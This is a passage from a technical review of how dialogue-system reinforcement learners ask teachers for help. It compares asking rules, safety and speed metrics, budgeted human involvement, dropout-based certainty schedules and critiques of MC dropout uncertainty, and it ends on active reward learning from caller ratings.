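One output, Q_turn, learns from the −1 for each turn, and the other, Q_succ, learns from the +30 for success. The two share a hidden layer, and each also has one of its own. Rewards are not discounted, so Q_succ is 30 times the predicted chance of success, and Q_turn is minus the predicted number of turns left. An ordinary Q-value gives only the total, so a value of 14 could mean a 60% chance of success with 4 turns to go (18 − 4) or an 80% chance with 10 turns to go (24 − 10).

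In Chang and colleagues' example, the student keeps asking the user to repeat. The total Q-value is similar on the first two turns, but on the second turn the network predicts fewer remaining turns and a lower chance of success. Failure prognosis triggers on the third turn, early enough for a teacher to step in before the user gives up.

Let T(s_t) be the value of Q_succ for the action the student is about to take on turn t. The student asks when

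T(s_t) < α · (average of T over the previous w turns),

with α = 1.2 and w = 25. No dialogue can last more than 20 turns, so the average always includes earlier dialogues. A fixed cutoff would be simpler, but Chang and colleagues rejected it because the scale of Q_succ changes during training. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar solution for a program that learns to drive. It requests advice when its uncertainty exceeds thresholds computed from recent values.

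Suppose T has averaged 15 over the last 25 turns, which corresponds to a 50% chance of success. The threshold is 1.2 × 15 = 18, or a 60% chance. If T is now 16, the student asks, even though T is slightly above average. If T is 20, the student acts alone. Because α is above 1, the student asks even when T is average and acts alone only when T is well above average.

The rule also becomes stricter as the student improves. When the average is 24, which corresponds to an 80% chance of success, the threshold is 28.8, and the student needs a predicted chance of 96% to act alone. Once the average passes 25, the threshold is higher than the 30 points a success can earn, so a student with accurate predictions would ask on every turn until the budget ran out.

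It is therefore surprising that failure prognosis left part of the budget unspent when the teacher gave example actions or used EAPC. With steady predictions, every turn would fall below the threshold, and the student would use up the budget about as fast as under early teaching. Chang and colleagues do not explain the unspent turns. The predictions may have swung widely, with a few very low values pulling the average down, or some may have been negative, which an untrained network can produce. If the average is −2, the threshold is −2.4, and the student asks only when the prediction is worse than usual.

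The sixth rule combines uncertainty with failure prognosis. The student asks only if the gap is below 10 and predicted success is below its threshold.

### Measuring safety and speed

Earlier studies judged safety and speed by looking at learning curves, which is hard when the curves cross. Chang and colleagues introduced one metric for safety and another for speed.

The Risk Index adds up how far the success rate falls below an acceptable level, here 65%, throughout training. Time above that level counts as zero. If the success rate is 55% for 500 dialogues, then 60% for 1,000, and above 65% from then on, the index is 0.10 × 500 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 100. This means users had about 100 fewer successful dialogues in the first 1,500 than they would have had at 65%. The success rate includes dialogues in which the teacher helped, because it measures what users experience during training.

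The Hitting Time estimates how many training dialogues the student needs to reach 70% in tests. Test results fluctuate too much to read this off directly, so Chang and colleagues first fit a smooth curve,

f(t) = a − b · exp(−(t/c)²),

where t is the number of dialogues, a is the final success rate, b is how far below it the student starts, and c is larger for slower learners. Setting f(t) to 0.70 and solving for t gives

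Hitting Time = c · √ln(b / (a − 0.70)).

If the fitted final rate is below 70%, there is no solution, and they report an "unacceptably large time".

The formula is very sensitive to the final rate when that rate is close to the target. For a student that starts at 50%, with c = 2,500, the Hitting Time is about 3,030 dialogues if the fitted final rate is 76% and about 3,350 if it is 74%. That difference of two percentage points could easily be noise, but it changes the result by more than 300 dialogues.

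### What the eighteen schemes achieved

Lower is better on both measures. Without a teacher, the Risk Index was 202.9 and the Hitting Time 3,204.

| Asking rule | Risk: critic advice | Risk: example actions | Risk: EAPC | Hitting Time: critic advice | Hitting Time: example actions | Hitting Time: EAPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 98.5 | 110.6 | 56.1 | 3,391 | 3,479 | 4,355 |
| Random | 193.4 | 102.4 | 65.5 | 3,669 | 3,519 | 2,979 |
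| Importance | 230.8 | 121.7 | 66.0 | 3,576 | 4,340 | 3,769 |
| Uncertainty | 183.5 | 95.8 | 44.5 | 3,230 | 2,955 | 3,300 |
| Failure prognosis | 154.4 | 86.2 | 53.6 | 3,089 | 2,921 | 2,798 |
| Uncertainty and failure prognosis | 131.6 | 101.8 | 54.6 | 2,891 | 3,393 | 2,702 |

How the teacher helps affects safety more than when the teacher helps. All six EAPC schemes have a Risk Index of 66 or less, while the other twelve schemes all score 86 or more. The safest scheme, EAPC with the uncertainty rule, cuts the index by 78%, from 202.9 to 44.5. This means roughly 158 more successful dialogues for at most 1,000 taught turns, or one for every six turns.

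The results for speed are much weaker. The fastest scheme, EAPC with the combined rule, reaches 70% after 2,702 dialogues, 16% sooner than the untaught student. But 11 of the 18 schemes, including the safest, are slower than no teaching at all. Chang and colleagues suggest that correct help can confuse the student if it is badly timed. Torrey and Taylor describe how a learner can also waste advice if its starting estimates are too high, because it keeps trying unexplored actions and puts off repeating the ones its teacher recommended.

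EAPC with early teaching is the slowest scheme, at 4,355 dialogues. This is hard to reconcile with the group's first experiment, where the same combination brought the student to nearly 70% after 500 dialogues. That student had 1,500 taught turns instead of 1,000, but this hardly seems enough to explain an almost ninefold difference. The curve fitting may be partly responsible, because a student that levels off just above 70% can get a very large Hitting Time even if it came close to the target early on.

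The uncertainty rule beats the importance rule in all six comparisons, as we would expect from the argument about reversible mistakes. Random asking beats the importance rule in five of the six. With EAPC, random asking is also faster than early teaching and the uncertainty rule. Failure prognosis is the most consistent rule. It beats the untaught student on both measures with every way of teaching, and with EAPC it ranks second of the 18 schemes on each.

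These rankings may not hold up. When the teacher gives example actions, a student that uses either uncertainty or failure prognosis alone learns faster than an untaught student, but one that uses both learns more slowly than the untaught one. Perhaps the combined rule asks too rarely there, or differences of a few hundred dialogues are noise. Each figure is based on eight runs, and Chang and colleagues give no error ranges or significance tests. They also chose the thresholds by experiment, which a company whose system learns from live customers could not do beforehand. The large safety advantage of EAPC deserves much more confidence than any ranking of the asking rules.

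### When most users never report success

Every user in the experiments so far reported whether the dialogue succeeded, but Chang and colleagues also repeated the EAPC experiments with only 30% of users giving feedback. By their definition, the student earns the +30 only if the user reports a success, so an unreported success is rewarded like a failure. This lowers the average reward for a success from 30 to 9. On average, a success in five turns is worth 4 points instead of 25, and a success in twelve turns is worth −3, the same as a dialogue in which the user hangs up after three turns.

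| Asking rule, with EAPC | Risk Index | Hitting Time |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 608.2 | not reached |
| Early | 223.0 | 6,882 |
| Random | 226.6 | not reached |
| Importance | 308.8 | 7,868 |
| Uncertainty | 183.3 | 5,877 |
| Failure prognosis | 171.5 | 6,753 |
| Uncertainty and failure prognosis | 155.4 | 8,421 |

The untaught student's Risk Index tripled, and teaching cut it by about half or more under every rule. This is the best case in the experiment for having a teacher, since a teacher can respond during the dialogue even if the user says nothing afterwards. The ranking of the rules also changed a great deal. The combined rule, previously the fastest to reach 70%, was now the slowest of the rules that reached it, and random asking, previously third, never reached it.

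### Budgeting conversations with real people

*Budgeted Policy Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) rations whole conversations instead of turns. The student learns to book cinema tickets, and in part of the work both the users and the teachers were real people. Each conversation uses one unit of the budget for every person involved. Practising with a world model, a neural network that learns to imitate users, uses no units. Talking to a real user uses one. A conversation in which a human agent takes the student's place and shows it how to serve a real user uses two.

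At each training step, the system first decides how much it may spend. It draws the amount from a Poisson distribution, which gives random whole numbers around a chosen mean. The mean falls steadily, on the assumption that the student needs people less as it and the world model improve. At step k of m, the mean is

λ_k = λ · (m + 1 − k) / m.

These means add up to λ(m + 1)/2, so setting λ to 2b/(m + 1) makes the expected total equal to the budget b. With 200 units and 200 steps, the mean is about 2 at the first step, 1 halfway through and 0.01 at the end.

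The system then picks a user goal to practise, such as four tickets for a particular film tomorrow. It sorts possible goals into 128 categories and favours those in which the student often fails or has had little practice. The student rehearses the chosen goal with the world model, and its success rate determines who gets involved:

- If it succeeds at least two thirds of the time, or the money for this step has run out, it learns from the rehearsals alone.
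- If it succeeds at most one third of the time and at least 2 units are left, a human agent demonstrates with a real user.
- Otherwise, a real user talks to the student.

This resembles failure prognosis, except that the system counts successes in simulated dialogues instead of using a Q-value to predict the outcome. Its weak point is the world model. If the world model simulates users who are unusually easy to satisfy, the student succeeds in the simulated dialogues and the system doesn't ask the teacher for help.

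In the experiment with people, volunteers from Microsoft Research took part, and each training run had a budget of 200. Zhang and colleagues compared their student with two others that spent the budget only on conversations with users. One was a plain deep Q-network and the other also had a world model. The success rates, from two training runs for each student, were:

| Student | After 100 epochs | After 150 epochs | After 200 epochs |
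|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 30.3% | 46.8% | 54.0% |
| With world model | 42.0% | 54.7% | 66.9% |
| With world model, budgeting and demonstrations | 75.4% | 78.7% | 76.3% |

The budgeted student led the one with only a world model by 33 percentage points after 100 epochs (rounds of training) and by 9 after 200, so its main advantage is that it learns much faster. In one sample dialogue, the student without demonstrations asks which theatre the user would like, and the user asks which one is available. The student never answers and repeats its questions until the dialogue runs out of turns. The budgeted student names a theatre and books the tickets.

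Some of this advantage probably comes from having demonstrations at all, because neither of the other students got any from the budget. But in a simulation where a trained policy stood in for the human agent, a student that spent everything on demonstrations at the start did worse than the budgeted one. Further simulated tests showed that the falling budget and the choice of goals both helped, and that the choice of goals helped more. Zhang and colleagues did not test the one-third and two-thirds thresholds separately, so it is unclear how much the rule for calling in people contributes.

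### Does the timing matter?

A rule for when to ask can also use the student's progress over time instead of its current state. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, had a simulated robot arm ask for help only when its performance got worse or stopped improving, and wait after each request before asking again. They report no human participants. The arm learned to pick up a cube every time, with half as many requests as an arm that always asked. But an arm that asked at random also succeeded every time, with slightly fewer requests. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the task's simplicity, since help is about equally useful at many moments. In a dialogue system, a bad week of training could also cause a progress rule to trigger requests on turns the student already handles well.

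A fair test of timing must give every rule the same amount of help. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) ran such a test in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, using language models as teachers on simple simulated navigation tasks. Their student predicts the answers it might get, estimates how much each would improve its result, and asks only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds the cost of asking. On one task, this raised the student's average return by about 0.03 over never asking, with around 80 requests in total. A student that always asked made about 3,400 requests and did worse than one that never asked, because the teacher's mistaken advice overrode a policy that was already improving.

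Shihab and colleagues then gave the same number of requests to a student that asked at random and to one that used them all early. The careful rule beat random asking in only one of four comparisons and never did significantly better than asking early. On the second task, advice brought no measurable benefit, but the student still made about 60 requests. They conclude that the gain came from asking sparingly on a task where advice helps, and that they had not shown a benefit from choosing when to ask. Chang and colleagues' experiment can't separate these two effects because some of their rules left part of the budget unspent.

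Timing matters more when the teacher is not available from the start. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, note that rules based on uncertainty trigger less often as the student settles into a policy, whether or not the policy is good. Suppose the restaurant student trains alone for 3,000 dialogues and learns to confirm everything twice. By the time a teacher becomes available, its Q-values may be so far apart that the gap is almost always above 10, so it will hardly ever ask. The student can also ask too often. A corrected turn goes into the replay memory with thousands of others, and the student may keep asking about the same situation until training has drawn that turn several times.

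Ilhan and colleagues base requests on how new the advice would be. To measure this, they take two networks with random starting weights and train one to reproduce the other's output, using only states where the teacher has given advice. The error starts large and shrinks with training, so it stays large in states where the student has never had help, however often it has been there alone. In a grid maze and five simplified Atari games, with a program as the teacher, the method did about as well as existing rules under normal conditions and significantly better in situations where those rules tend to fail, such as when the teacher arrives late.

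## Companion learning with dropout: less help as the agent grows certain

Chang and colleagues' asking rules rationed a fixed number of taught turns. Chen, Zhou and colleagues, from the same Shanghai group, used a teacher that the student could consult without limit. But this teacher was a set of hand-written rules that a good student should eventually outperform, so the student had to stop relying on it at some point. The researchers therefore reduced the help as the student became more certain of its own decisions, and called the set-up companion learning.

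### A teacher made of three rules

On each turn, the teacher goes through three rules in order and follows the first one that applies:

1. If the most likely value of a slot has a probability of at least 0.1 but less than 0.6, confirm it.
2. If a slot has a value that is more likely than "not mentioned", offer a restaurant.
3. Otherwise, pick area, food or price range at random and ask for it.

In the restaurant search, the noisy answer gives Chinese a probability of 0.55, so the teacher asks the user to confirm it. The user's "yes" raises the probability to 0.92. The second rule then applies, and the teacher offers a Chinese restaurant without asking about the area. A user who wants to eat in the north of the city has to correct the teacher. The rules succeeded in 69.5% of dialogues with the simulated diner.

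Chen, Zhou and colleagues explicitly replaced the human teacher with rules, although Dai and colleagues describe this teacher as human in their 2020 survey. The confusion is understandable, because companion teaching was designed for people and companion learning has the same two switches. The difference matters when interpreting the results, because the rule-based teacher scores every turn until teaching ends, which would require constant work from a person.

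Asking the teacher carries no penalty, so the student should use the teacher's action whenever the teacher is more likely to be right. The teacher's rules never improve, so as the student gets better, their help becomes useless in more and more situations and then harmful. The system uses the student's certainty to decide when to reduce that help.

### Thirty-two votes

Dropout switches off a neural network's hidden units at random during training, so the network can't depend on any one of them and is less likely to fit its training data too closely. The student's network has two hidden layers of 128 units. Each unit is off with probability 0.2, so about 26 units per layer are off at any time, and the network multiplies the other units' outputs by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 to compensate.

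The system keeps dropout on when the student chooses an action, although developers normally turn it off when they use a trained network. It runs the current dialogue state through the network 32 times, each time with a different random set of units off. Each pass counts as one vote for the action with the highest Q-value. The student chooses the action with the most votes, and its certainty is that action's share of the vote.

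In the fourth turn of the restaurant search, the tracker can't distinguish north from south. If 24 passes vote to ask "north or south?", 6 to confirm north and 2 to offer a restaurant in the north, the student asks the user the question, with a certainty of 24/32 = 0.75. If the votes split 12, 11 and 9, it still asks, but with a certainty of 0.375.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues rejected the more common measure, the variance of the Q-values across passes, because variance has no fixed scale, so it is hard to say how much is too much. A share of votes always lies between 0 and 1. It also avoids the weakness of the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value, because a terrible action gets no votes and so doesn't affect certainty.

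The vote in a single turn is fairly noisy. If each pass has a 75% chance of voting for the leading action, the share of votes for that action in 32 passes has a standard error of about 0.08. This noise matters little here because the system averages certainty over many turns before using it.

### How the help declines

After each dialogue, the system averages the student's certainty over all the turns. If the winning actions in a five-turn dialogue got 24, 29, 32, 16 and 27 votes out of 32, the average certainty is 128/160, or 0.8. These averages vary a lot from one dialogue to the next, so the system smooths them by averaging over the last W dialogues. With W = 3 and averages of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75, the smoothed certainty is 0.75.

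The system then computes how far the smoothed certainty is below a threshold:

ΔC = max(0, C_th − C),

where C is the smoothed certainty and C_th is the threshold. This distance determines p_tea, the probability that the teacher's action replaces the student's on any turn of the next dialogue. The formula is in the supplementary materials:

p_tea = (√5 + 1)/2 − 1 / (λ + (√5 − 1)/2), with λ = ΔC / (C_th − C_min).

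C_min is the lowest smoothed certainty that the student reached in the experiments, so λ is 1 when the student is at its least certain and 0 at the threshold. The constants make p_tea equal 1 and 0 at those two points. If the threshold were 0.9 and the minimum 0.5, the schedule would look like this:

| Smoothed certainty | λ | Chance that the teacher acts | Chance on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
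| 0.50 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 89% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 72% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 47% | 25% |
| 0.86 | 0.1 | 23% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Chen, Zhou and colleagues first tried a straight line, but performance fell sharply in the early stages. The curve keeps the teacher's help high for longer, then reduces it faster. In the table, help falls by only 4 percentage points over the first 0.04 rise in certainty, but by 23 points over the last.

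The student's certainty about the current turn does not affect whether the teacher acts on that turn. When the smoothed certainty is 0.75, the teacher acts with a probability of 61% on every turn of the next dialogue, whether the student's 32 votes are unanimous or split five ways. Dai and colleagues present the method as an example of a system that actively seeks help, but the student never requests help with a particular decision. Its smoothed certainty sets how often the teacher acts, and the turns are chosen at random. The experiment did not include the natural comparison with a student that used the teacher's action only when its votes were split.

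There are two reasons to reduce help gradually. First, Chen, Zhou and colleagues argue that if the teacher handled every turn and then left, the system's behaviour would change suddenly and its success rate could drop sharply. Second, a student needs experience of its own mistakes, as the earlier example of the overrated restaurant offer showed. With p_tea at 72%, the teacher handles all five turns in only about a fifth of five-turn dialogues. In nearly all of the others, both act, so the student can try its own choices while the teacher still handles most turns.

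The schedule needs values for the threshold, W and C_min in advance, but Chen, Zhou and colleagues give none for the threshold or W, and a company launching a new system would not yet know C_min. The threshold needs the most care. Certainty rises during training and then levels off, and if it levels off below the threshold, teaching never ends. If the threshold is too low, teaching ends while the student is still worse than the rules.

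### Teaching never restarts

While teaching is on, help can increase as well as decrease, because the system recalculates p_tea before every dialogue. In the table above, if the student's certainty drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the teacher's share of turns rises from 47% back to 72%.

This stops when the smoothed certainty has stayed at or above the threshold for about W dialogues in a row. The algorithm then sets p_tea to zero and turns off the switch that records whether teaching is on. It recalculates p_tea only while the switch is on, and no step turns the switch back on, so the system never checks the student's certainty against the threshold again.

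Suppose the restaurant service is later offered at a railway station, where noise causes far more recognition errors and the student's certainty falls to 0.60. The schedule would now give the teacher 89% of turns, but the teacher takes none. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the simulated users stayed the same throughout.

By then the student may be better than the rules even when it is uncertain. If the system kept recalculating p_tea, a temporary drop in certainty would replace a student that succeeds 75% of the time with a teacher that succeeds 69.5% of the time. Recalculating p_tea and running the rules would both be easy, but to restart teaching safely, the system would also have to compare the student's recent success rate with the teacher's, which the schedule never does.

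### Scores and separate memories

While teaching is on, the teacher also gives critic advice on every turn. The system adds 0.05 to the reward if the action sent to the user is the one the rules would choose, and subtracts 0.05 otherwise. Each turn already carries a penalty of 0.05, so agreeing with the teacher cancels the penalty and disagreeing doubles it. A dialogue that succeeds in five turns, normally worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, is worth 1 if the student always agrees and 0.5 if it never does.

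Like the extra rewards in the first companion-teaching experiment, these scores can favour the teacher's bad habits. Once the user has confirmed "Chinese", the teacher's rules offer a restaurant immediately. Asking for the area first takes one more turn, so under the ordinary rewards it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Under the teacher's scoring, asking lowers the reward by 0.10 and an immediate offer doesn't lower it, so asking has to raise the chance of success by more than 10 points. This bias ends soon after teaching does, because the system stops adding the scores and newer steps gradually replace the old ones in the student's replay memory.

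The student has two replay memories, one for turns when the teacher acted and one for turns when the student acted. At each training step, the system draws a small batch from the teacher's memory with probability p_tea, and from the student's memory otherwise. So p_tea controls both how often the teacher acts and how often the student learns from the teacher's past actions.

A single memory would give earlier teaching more influence. If it held 4,000 taught turns and 1,000 of the student's own, 80% of the training examples would come from the teacher, even if the teacher now acted on only 23% of turns. With separate memories, the teacher's share falls to 23% immediately and to zero when teaching ends, so the student never trains on the teacher's examples again.

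### Safety loss and efficiency loss

Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 dialogues and averaged the results over 40 runs, five times as many as Chang and colleagues used. They measured success as the average over the last 1,000 dialogues, including those in which the teacher helped.

Their safety loss is the same calculation as Chang and colleagues' Risk Index, but with an acceptable success rate of 69.5% instead of 65%, to match the teacher's own success rate.

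The efficiency loss compares the success rate with a target of 74.9% and multiplies each shortfall by the number of the dialogue:

efficiency loss = Σ max(0, 0.749 − S_e) · e,

where S_e is the success rate at dialogue e. Late failures therefore weigh much more than early ones. A shortfall of 5 percentage points during the first 500 dialogues adds about 6,300. The same shortfall from dialogue 5,001 to dialogue 5,500 adds about 131,000.

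The two measures capture different failings. A system that followed the three rules forever would have a safety loss of zero, because the rules define the acceptable level. But it would never reach the target, and its efficiency loss would be about 2.7 million.

| Student | Safety loss | Efficiency loss (× 10,000) | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-network, no teacher | 1,043.3 | 534.7 | 68.4% |
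| Dropout with one pass, no teacher | 321.4 | 249.1 | 70.9% |
| Dropout with 32 votes, no teacher | 258.0 | 75.6 | 74.9% |
| 32 votes, teacher for the first 500 dialogues | 48.8 | 58.0 | 75.1% |
| 32 votes, declining help, one memory | 30.6 | 62.6 | 74.9% |
| 32 votes, declining help, separate memories | 18.6 | 53.5 | 75.1% |

The largest improvement in the table comes from replacing the ordinary network with the voting one, which prevents about 785 failures without a teacher. Adding the best form of teaching prevents another 239. The ordinary network without teaching did worse than the fixed rules on both measures, so it is a weak baseline.

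Final success was about 75% for all four students that vote, with or without a teacher, but teaching changed how users fared while the student was learning. Without a teacher, users had 258 fewer successes than they would have had with the rules, and with the best teaching they had only 19 fewer. That is a large benefit for a company that has to keep its early customers.

The declining schedule with one memory has a 37% lower safety loss than teaching for the first 500 dialogues, and separate memories reduce the loss by another 39%. The second comparison is easier to interpret because only the memories differ. In the first, only the student with declining help received the teacher's scores. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also do not report how many turns the teacher handled, so that student may simply have had more help.

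The efficiency results are less convincing. With one memory, students learned more slowly under the declining schedule than when taught for 500 dialogues. With separate memories, they learned slightly faster. The students' final success rates are all very close to the 74.9% target, and the loss weights late shortfalls heavily. A student that stayed half a percentage point below the target for the last 2,000 dialogues would add 90,000 to its loss, which is almost the whole difference between the best and worst of the three taught students. Forty runs make it less likely that such a difference is due to chance, but the paper gives no error ranges to confirm this.

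They also tested the more common approach of imitating the teacher before learning by reward. They trained a student to copy 500 dialogues from the rule-based teacher. This student used a different learning method, actor-critic, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. Its success rate fell steeply once it started learning by reward, and its safety loss was 176.9. They argue that imitation left it stuck in the teacher's imperfect habits, and that it had to get worse before it could improve. Comparing it with the voting students is not a fair test of imitation, because actor-critic was already much less safe without a teacher, with a loss of 1,020.8.

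### The student improves the teacher's rules

Chen, Zhou and colleagues used a trained student with a 76.7% success rate to find faults in the rules. They ran 5,000 dialogues using the rules, recorded what the student would have done on each turn, and looked for the situations in which its choices most often differed from those of the rules.

One was the offer based on a single constraint. On more than half of the turns where the rules made such an offer, the student would have done something else, often asking for the area. Chen, Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote a new rule, applied before any offer, that makes the system ask for the area if it knows only one constraint and that constraint is not the area.

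The other disagreement was about confirmation. Where the rules confirmed an area, a price range or a name, the student often preferred to offer a restaurant that matched two constraints. The researchers changed the first rule so that it confirms these slots only if "not mentioned" is more likely than the best value, and left the rule for food unchanged.

Both changes affect the restaurant search. After the user confirms "Chinese", the revised teacher correctly asks for the area. The user's answer is poorly recognised, so the probabilities are 0.45 for north, 0.40 for south and 0.15 for "not mentioned". The original rule would confirm north with the user, but the revised one offers a Chinese restaurant in the north, which is more likely than not to be the wrong area.

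| Rules | Success | Turns per dialogue | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.5% | 4.58 | 0.466 |
| With the question about area | 74.9% | 5.16 | 0.491 |
| With fewer confirmations | 70.5% | 4.44 | 0.482 |
| With both changes | 75.3% | 4.98 | 0.504 |
| The student | 76.7% | 5.10 | 0.512 |

Asking for the area accounts for most of the improvement and adds about half a turn. Confirming less makes dialogues shorter and slightly more successful, so guessing north seems to help on average. Presumably the simulated user usually corrects a wrong offer instead of giving up. Real diners might be less patient, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested the new rules only on the simulator used to train the student.

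This is the only part of the work in which people used what the student had learned. They read its disagreements with the teacher, decided which ones made sense and turned those into two rules that a developer can check. The revised rules closed four fifths of the gap between teacher and student. They are also slot-specific, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues think such rules would have been hard to design at the outset. The procedure for counting constraints in the supplementary materials stops at the first one it finds, so it could never make an offer based on two. This is probably a misprint.

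### Do the votes measure ignorance?

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) makes the case for using dropout in this way. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, and the distribution narrows as data comes in. Calculating these distributions exactly takes too much computation for all but small networks. The paper proves that training with dropout approximates this calculation for a particular statistical model, the deep Gaussian process. Each random set of switched-off units then acts as one draw from the distribution over possible networks. If the draws give different answers, there is not enough data to determine which is right.

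Gal and Ghahramani showed the effect on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using a picture of a 1 that they rotated step by step. The network called the first five pictures a 1, the next two a 5 and the last five a 7. For the middle pictures, its outputs varied widely over 100 passes, even where a single pass could look confident. They suggest that a system should ask a person in such cases. One of the measures they recommend is the variation ratio, the share of passes that do not choose the most common answer. Chen, Zhou and colleagues present their certainty measure as new, but it is one minus this ratio.

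Gal and Ghahramani also tested dropout in reinforcement learning. Their simulated agent chose each action with a single random pass and reached a given reward after 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that explored by occasional random actions. The dropout agent later stopped improving because it kept acting partly at random. This randomness may also explain why the restaurant student with one pass finished at 70.9% and the one with 32 votes at 74.9%, since a majority vote removes most of it.

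Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the spread of the passes need not shrink as data accumulates. In their proof, training minimises the average error over the data plus a penalty that does not depend on the data. Repeating every example a thousand times leaves the average error unchanged for any set of weights, so the best weights are also unchanged. Since the dropout rate is fixed at 0.2 in both cases, the spread of the passes stays the same too.

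They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, since real data isn't made of exact copies. In the restaurant experiment, certainty did rise with training. But certainty can rise even when the spread of Q-values across passes doesn't shrink. Suppose each pass adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every Q-value, independently for each action. If the student rates asking at 20 and offering at 19, asking wins about 64% of the votes. If training moves the ratings to 28 and 12.5, asking wins practically all of them with the same noise. In this example, the votes measure the gap between the best actions' ratings rather than how much the student knows about those actions.

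As a result, a student that has learned that two actions are equally good will split its votes between them indefinitely, even though it has nothing left to learn. A student that wrongly rates one action far above the others will be almost unanimous. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), also led by Osband, describes similar split votes in a related method that trains ten partly separate networks and lets them vote. In Atari games, the networks agreed at crucial moments and differed where the choice mattered less. A split vote may therefore be a poor reason to call a teacher, because either action may be good enough.

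A second problem, raised by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, is that a Q-network's targets depend on its own uncertain estimates for the next state. Suppose the first state always leads to the second, and the second has a value of 20, give or take 5. The first state's value should then be equally uncertain. But if training minimises the squared difference from the target and treats the two states' values as independent, the best solution for the first is an estimate of 20 with no uncertainty. A student could therefore be certain about its opening question while its estimates for what follows are still very uncertain.

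Dropout can also underestimate uncertainty in situations that fall between familiar ones. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *Pathologies of Factorised Gaussian and MC Dropout Posteriors in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that some simple networks with one hidden layer can't fit two separate clusters of data confidently while being less certain between them. For a dialogue system, the clusters might be calls from quiet rooms and busy streets, with moderately noisy calls in between. The proof does not cover the restaurant student, which has two hidden layers.

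Gal accepted part of the criticism in *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017), which explains that with a fixed dropout rate, a network could remove its uncertainty completely only by setting its weights to zero, which would make it useless. The paper lets training adjust the rate. On artificial data, the rate fell from about 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. This answers the objection about duplicated data in principle, but Osband and colleagues reply that it does not guarantee how quickly the uncertainty becomes accurate. *MEET* (2022) cites a comparison in which methods that train several networks on different samples of the data did better than dropout with a learned rate.

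The evidence from games is mostly against dropout. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) reports that a network with dropout scored worse than one without it on four Atari games and sometimes worse than random play. That network's dropout rate was 0.5, much higher than the restaurant student's 0.2.

*Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić, 2017) is more relevant because it compared several ways to estimate uncertainty in a dialogue system, using a simulated version of the same restaurant task. With dropout, the policy learned no faster or more stably than an ordinary deep Q-network that explored at random. Learning the dropout rate did not help, and neither did training several networks. Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a mean and a variance for every weight, was the best neural method.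 It performed nearly as well as a Gaussian-process method that was accurate but slow to compute.

They also trained the policies with errors in 15% of the user's messages and tested them with errors in 45%. The Gaussian process did best, with Bayes-by-Backprop close behind. The dropout policies did considerably worse, and by the end of training even the ordinary network was outperforming them.

These results are hard to reconcile with those from Shanghai, where one-pass dropout cut the safety loss by more than two thirds. Each Cambridge result averages only three runs, compared with 40 in Shanghai. But the ordinary network in Shanghai performed so poorly that almost any change might have helped. The Cambridge comparison did not include the 32-vote method, so that method's advantage over a single pass may well be real.

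The criticisms also matter less for the declining schedule than for a student that would decide turn by turn whether to ask for help. The schedule uses only an average over many dialogues, so it works as long as average certainty rises roughly in step with the student's skill. Separation between Q-values may be good enough for that, but so might a simple count of dialogues. Chen, Zhou and colleagues did not compare their schedule with one that reduced help at the same pace regardless of certainty. They also did not check whether the student made more mistakes on turns where its votes were split, which a designer would need to know before using those votes to decide when to call a person.

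## Asking users for a rating only when the reward estimate is unsure

The restaurant student's 32 votes measured uncertainty about its next action. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) uses uncertainty about the reward instead. Its Cambridge system takes phone calls from people looking for a restaurant and, when it can't tell whether a call succeeded, asks the caller. The teacher is a real user, who gives only a score and doesn't say which action would have been better. The system's uncertainty about its policy doesn't affect whether it asks.

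### Why the reward is hard to get

A program that simulates a diner contains the diner's goal, so it can calculate the reward itself. Developers don't know a real caller's goal unless they assign it. In a trial, they can give each caller a task and check afterwards whether the system supplied everything on the list, but they can't do this with the public. The check is also strict, because a caller who forgets to ask for the phone number fails the task even if they hang up satisfied.

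Asking callers for a rating makes the call longer, and many people hang up as soon as they have what they need. Su, Gašić and Young (2018) explain in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* that the answers are also unreliable, because paid callers forget parts of their task and worry that their answer will affect their pay, and ordinary callers may not want to be impolite.

The same group had earlier trained only on calls where the caller's rating agreed with the task check. In the 2016 experiment, this took about 700 calls to produce 500 usable ones, and it still required knowing the task in advance. By contrast, in Chang and colleagues' simulated test with sparse feedback, a success that nobody reported earned no reward. The Cambridge system instead fills in the missing ratings with predictions.

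### Turning a call into a prediction

Calls vary in length, so the system first turns each one into a vector of 64 numbers. It describes each turn with 74 numbers, which cover the caller's most likely meaning, the dialogue state, the system's action and the turn number. A neural network reads the turns forwards and backwards, and its internal values are averaged over the call to give the vector. The network is trained together with a second one that rebuilds the turns from the vector, which forces the vector to retain the call's main features. This training needs no ratings, and Su and colleagues used 8,565 earlier calls from paid users for it. The vectors strongly reflected call length. Many long failed calls lay close together, but other failed calls were scattered among the successful ones.

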